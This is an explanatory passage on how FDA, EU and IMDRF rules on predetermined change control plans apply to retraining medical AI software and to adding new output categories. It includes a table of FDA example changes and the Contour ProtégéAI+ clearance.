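Regulators from several countries published similar principles for medical software in August 2026. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) states that acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. A test with 50 examples and no confidence interval would be unlikely to meet that standard.

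### Does a new category need a new approval?

The EU and FDA texts do not use the terms "instance-incremental" or "class-incremental", but the FDA's hypothetical examples include both kinds of change, so readers can compare how the agency would treat them. The middle column below is an interpretation.

| Change in the FDA's example | Closest machine-learning setting | New application? |
|---|---|---|
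| Retrain a patient alarm on more data to reduce false alarms, as planned | New examples of known classes | No |
| Market the retrained alarm as predicting instability before it begins | New task | Yes |
| Use a skin-lesion tool with new smartphones that meet the planned specifications | Known classes, new source of inputs | No |
| Use the same tool with a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention | Known classes, new kind of input | Yes |
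| Retrain a ventilator tool with a different way of determining the correct answer from the one in the plan | Possible change in what the labels mean | Yes |
| Add detection of a collapsed lung to a tool that checks feeding tubes | New output | Yes |

The alarm example uses a non-inferiority test like the one for the report sorter. The manufacturer has to show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that sensitivity (another name for recall) has stayed within a set margin of the original device's.

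In these examples, a change needs a new application unless the plan covered it and was followed. Even retraining for known classes can require one. For instance, the FDA describes a shoulder-imaging tool that a manufacturer retrains on new images. The manufacturer has to apply again if it wants to advertise better performance in a subgroup of children and the plan doesn't mention this.

An update plan can also cover new outputs. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared Contour ProtégéAI+, software that outlines organs and other structures on medical scans to help plan radiation therapy. Its update plan covers retraining existing models and adding specific new models and outlines. If an earlier model already outlines a structure, the manufacturer tests whether the new one performs at least nearly as well. If no earlier model does, the manufacturer uses criteria from a professional association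 and from similar devices. Adding a new outline doesn't necessarily involve class-incremental learning, because the manufacturer can train a separate network for it.

The EU texts don't give an example of adding a category. They most naturally read as allowing a provider to include a specific new category among its pre-determined changes, as long as the system's intended purpose stays the same. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a team that retrains a model by hand, because Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual updates.

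In practice, both sets of rules probably favour retraining on known classes, because a manufacturer can describe this retraining in advance. A plan can't include a class that nobody expected, such as a new kind of attack, so adding it as an output may well require a new approval. While the team waits for approval, people can review inputs that seem to belong to the new class.
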